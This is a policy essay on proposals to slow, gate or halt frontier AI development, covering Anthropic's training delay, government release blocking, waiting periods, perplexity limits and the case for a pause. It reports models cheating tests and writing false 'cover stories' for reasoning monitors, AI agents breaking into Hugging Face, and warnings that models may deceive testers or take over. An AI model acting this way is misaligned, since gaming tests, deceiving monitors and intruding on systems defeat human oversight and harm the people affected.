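Anthropic's delays in November were voluntary, so it can end them whenever it chooses. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also has shareholders to satisfy. It listed on the stock market on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On the day Amodei announced the training delay, the shares rose 15.9%. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though one day's price movement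 can have many causes.

Anthropic's actions in June show these pressures acting at the same time. According to The Next Web, the company filed for its listing on 1 June, called for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June without pausing itself, and released Fable 5 on 9 June.

Employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed in July. They warn that AI could soon automate AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone down.

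For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

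Two of their reasons bear directly on safeguards. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. The most advanced models have also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for monitors. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would then miss the behavior it was built to detect.

Anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff agree with them, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these sources know about models that outsiders haven't tested. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to its training delay.

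### Releasing a model only when its safeguards are ready

Developers could respond to these worries by continuing to build at full speed and releasing each model only when its safeguards are good enough. This keeps most of the benefits of AI and needs no agreement with competitors. It is also a plausible way to limit misuse of current models. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate for what is coming, concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. That may be too generous about cyberattacks, since experts keep breaking those safeguards.

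Deciding whether to release a model comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If safeguards don't catch up, a rule about release could also leave the strongest models inside a few companies indefinitely. Some people see that as a solution, in which the public would get only selected products for science or business. It would make misuse by outsiders harder but give those companies' leaders abilities that nobody else has.

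#### What the law requires

At present, it is mostly the developer who decides when safeguards are good enough. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, disclose their tests and report critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer for breaking its published procedures, but the developer decides what those procedures contain.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they define themselves.

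President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the US federal government a somewhat larger role. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wanted it to make testing mandatory.

#### Letting government block a release

Amodei modelled his own June proposal on aviation safety. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's release. Axios described Anthropic's proposals as far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

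In November Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use, which a rule about release does not cover. The government would be able to stop these too, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving government this power. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. A regulator would have the same thin evidence that Anthropic had when it decided whether Mythos 5 could replace rare weapons specialists. Lifland still prefers a government's judgement to that of a company weighing public danger against its own revenue.

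The shutdown of Fable 5 in June was an early example of a dispute over halting a model. The government and Anthropic disagreed about the jailbreak, and a published standard of evidence would have made it easier to tell which was right.

### Slowing development as well

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing development itself, with outside evaluators confirming that companies have taken enough time to align and safeguard their models.

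Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

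By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the idea, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing in principle commits a company to very little, however, and The Information, in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, expected the companies to find it hard to agree on a method.

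#### How much time the proposals would gain

One proposed method is to make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effects of both waits and of the six-week training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive.

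| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

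The training delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and apply the improvements when training starts. Similarly, during a waiting period they work with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same model, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. The delay's effect also depends on what drives progress. If large training runs matter more than they do in that model, a six-week delay could set progress back by much closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. That figure measures only how much later the danger arrives, so the six weeks could still be valuable if the reassigned staff find better ways to secure and align the AI model.

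None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months after every new model. The ratio is higher for a 14-day wait, at about 2.6, so waits longer than 60 days may gain even less per day.

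#### What the companies would measure

A shared limit on AI also needs a shared measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, argues for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. 凤凰网 reports that the limit would rise as confidence in safety grew, and that companies would have to prove their safeguards matched each new level of ability. OpenAI didn't explain how anyone would enforce this.

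Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

*log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of log(probability the model gave each actual token)*

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a lower score means better prediction. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had met a specific safety goal, such as finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's reasoning.

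Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and the logarithms add up to −700 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first model scores 0.70, while the second scores 0.56 and appears to have passed the limit long ago. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this part of the problem. But Pachocki admits that perplexity misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without its score changing.

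#### Why companies want government involved

Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, which generally forbids agreements to limit production. Amodei therefore thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that the whole industry could adopt. OpenAI makes a related argument for common standards, which would keep the more careful companies from falling behind.

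A law in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but wants an extra year or two. If only the American companies slowed down by that much, they would lose their lead before the extra time was up. Amodei would keep export restrictions on advanced chips to slow China, while also seeking an agreement with it. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, which makes an international agreement close to essential.

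### Halting development

Advocates of a halt think pacing leaves most of the danger in place. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and his advice is "You need to stop the car!" He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h, but raised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

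Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait might gain a month or so, which would be useful but far too short on that timescale.

People who want to halt development rather than release argue that controlling release comes too late for a sufficiently capable model. A developer has to train the model before testing it, and a model that can deceive its testers might pass. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Some campaigners add that the restriction must be worldwide. They argue that if democracies raced to stay ahead instead, their companies would still cut corners, and a country that was losing might attack before its rival's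 lead became decisive.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first step of this argument, but it doesn't show that a model can deceive every test, since people eventually discovered the attack. The disagreement is mainly about future models, so today's success or failure in stopping misuse can't settle it. Mowshowitz can therefore accept that current safeguards mostly work and still reject the companies' strategy.

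#### Lost benefits

A halt would delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-year delay could be fatal for people whose disease is a few years from being curable.

The size of the possible disaster matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would save 10 million lives a year, so a two-year halt would lead to 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the halt saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk is substantial, and that two years of research would noticeably reduce it, can't reject a halt only because it would delay cures. But this calculation assumes that the halt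 lowers the risk. If it lets a less careful developer get ahead, it could increase the risk of disaster as well as delay cures.

#### Rival companies and rival states

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to explain why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. If a good outcome is 80% likely when Anthropic builds the technology first and 60% likely when a competitor does, stopping alone would lower the odds.

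The conclusion changes if stopping could persuade others to stop. Suppose a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Anthropic should then stop if doing so has more than about a 57% chance of bringing the slowdown about. That is a high threshold for a single company, but it falls to about 14% if Anthropic's own chance of a good outcome is 65% instead of 80%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge impartially.

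A government can do more than a company, because it can stop all the developers in its country at once and negotiate with other states. Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that China matters but notes that the United States has other ways to slow it, and supports three bills for that purpose. Lifland would pause AI research and development now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

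This plan leaves open whether China will cooperate, so the United States would need time to find out. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could probably pause for two or three months and stay ahead, but negotiators would also have to agree on how each side could verify that the other had stopped. If the talks took a year, the lead could be gone before the United States knew whether China would agree.
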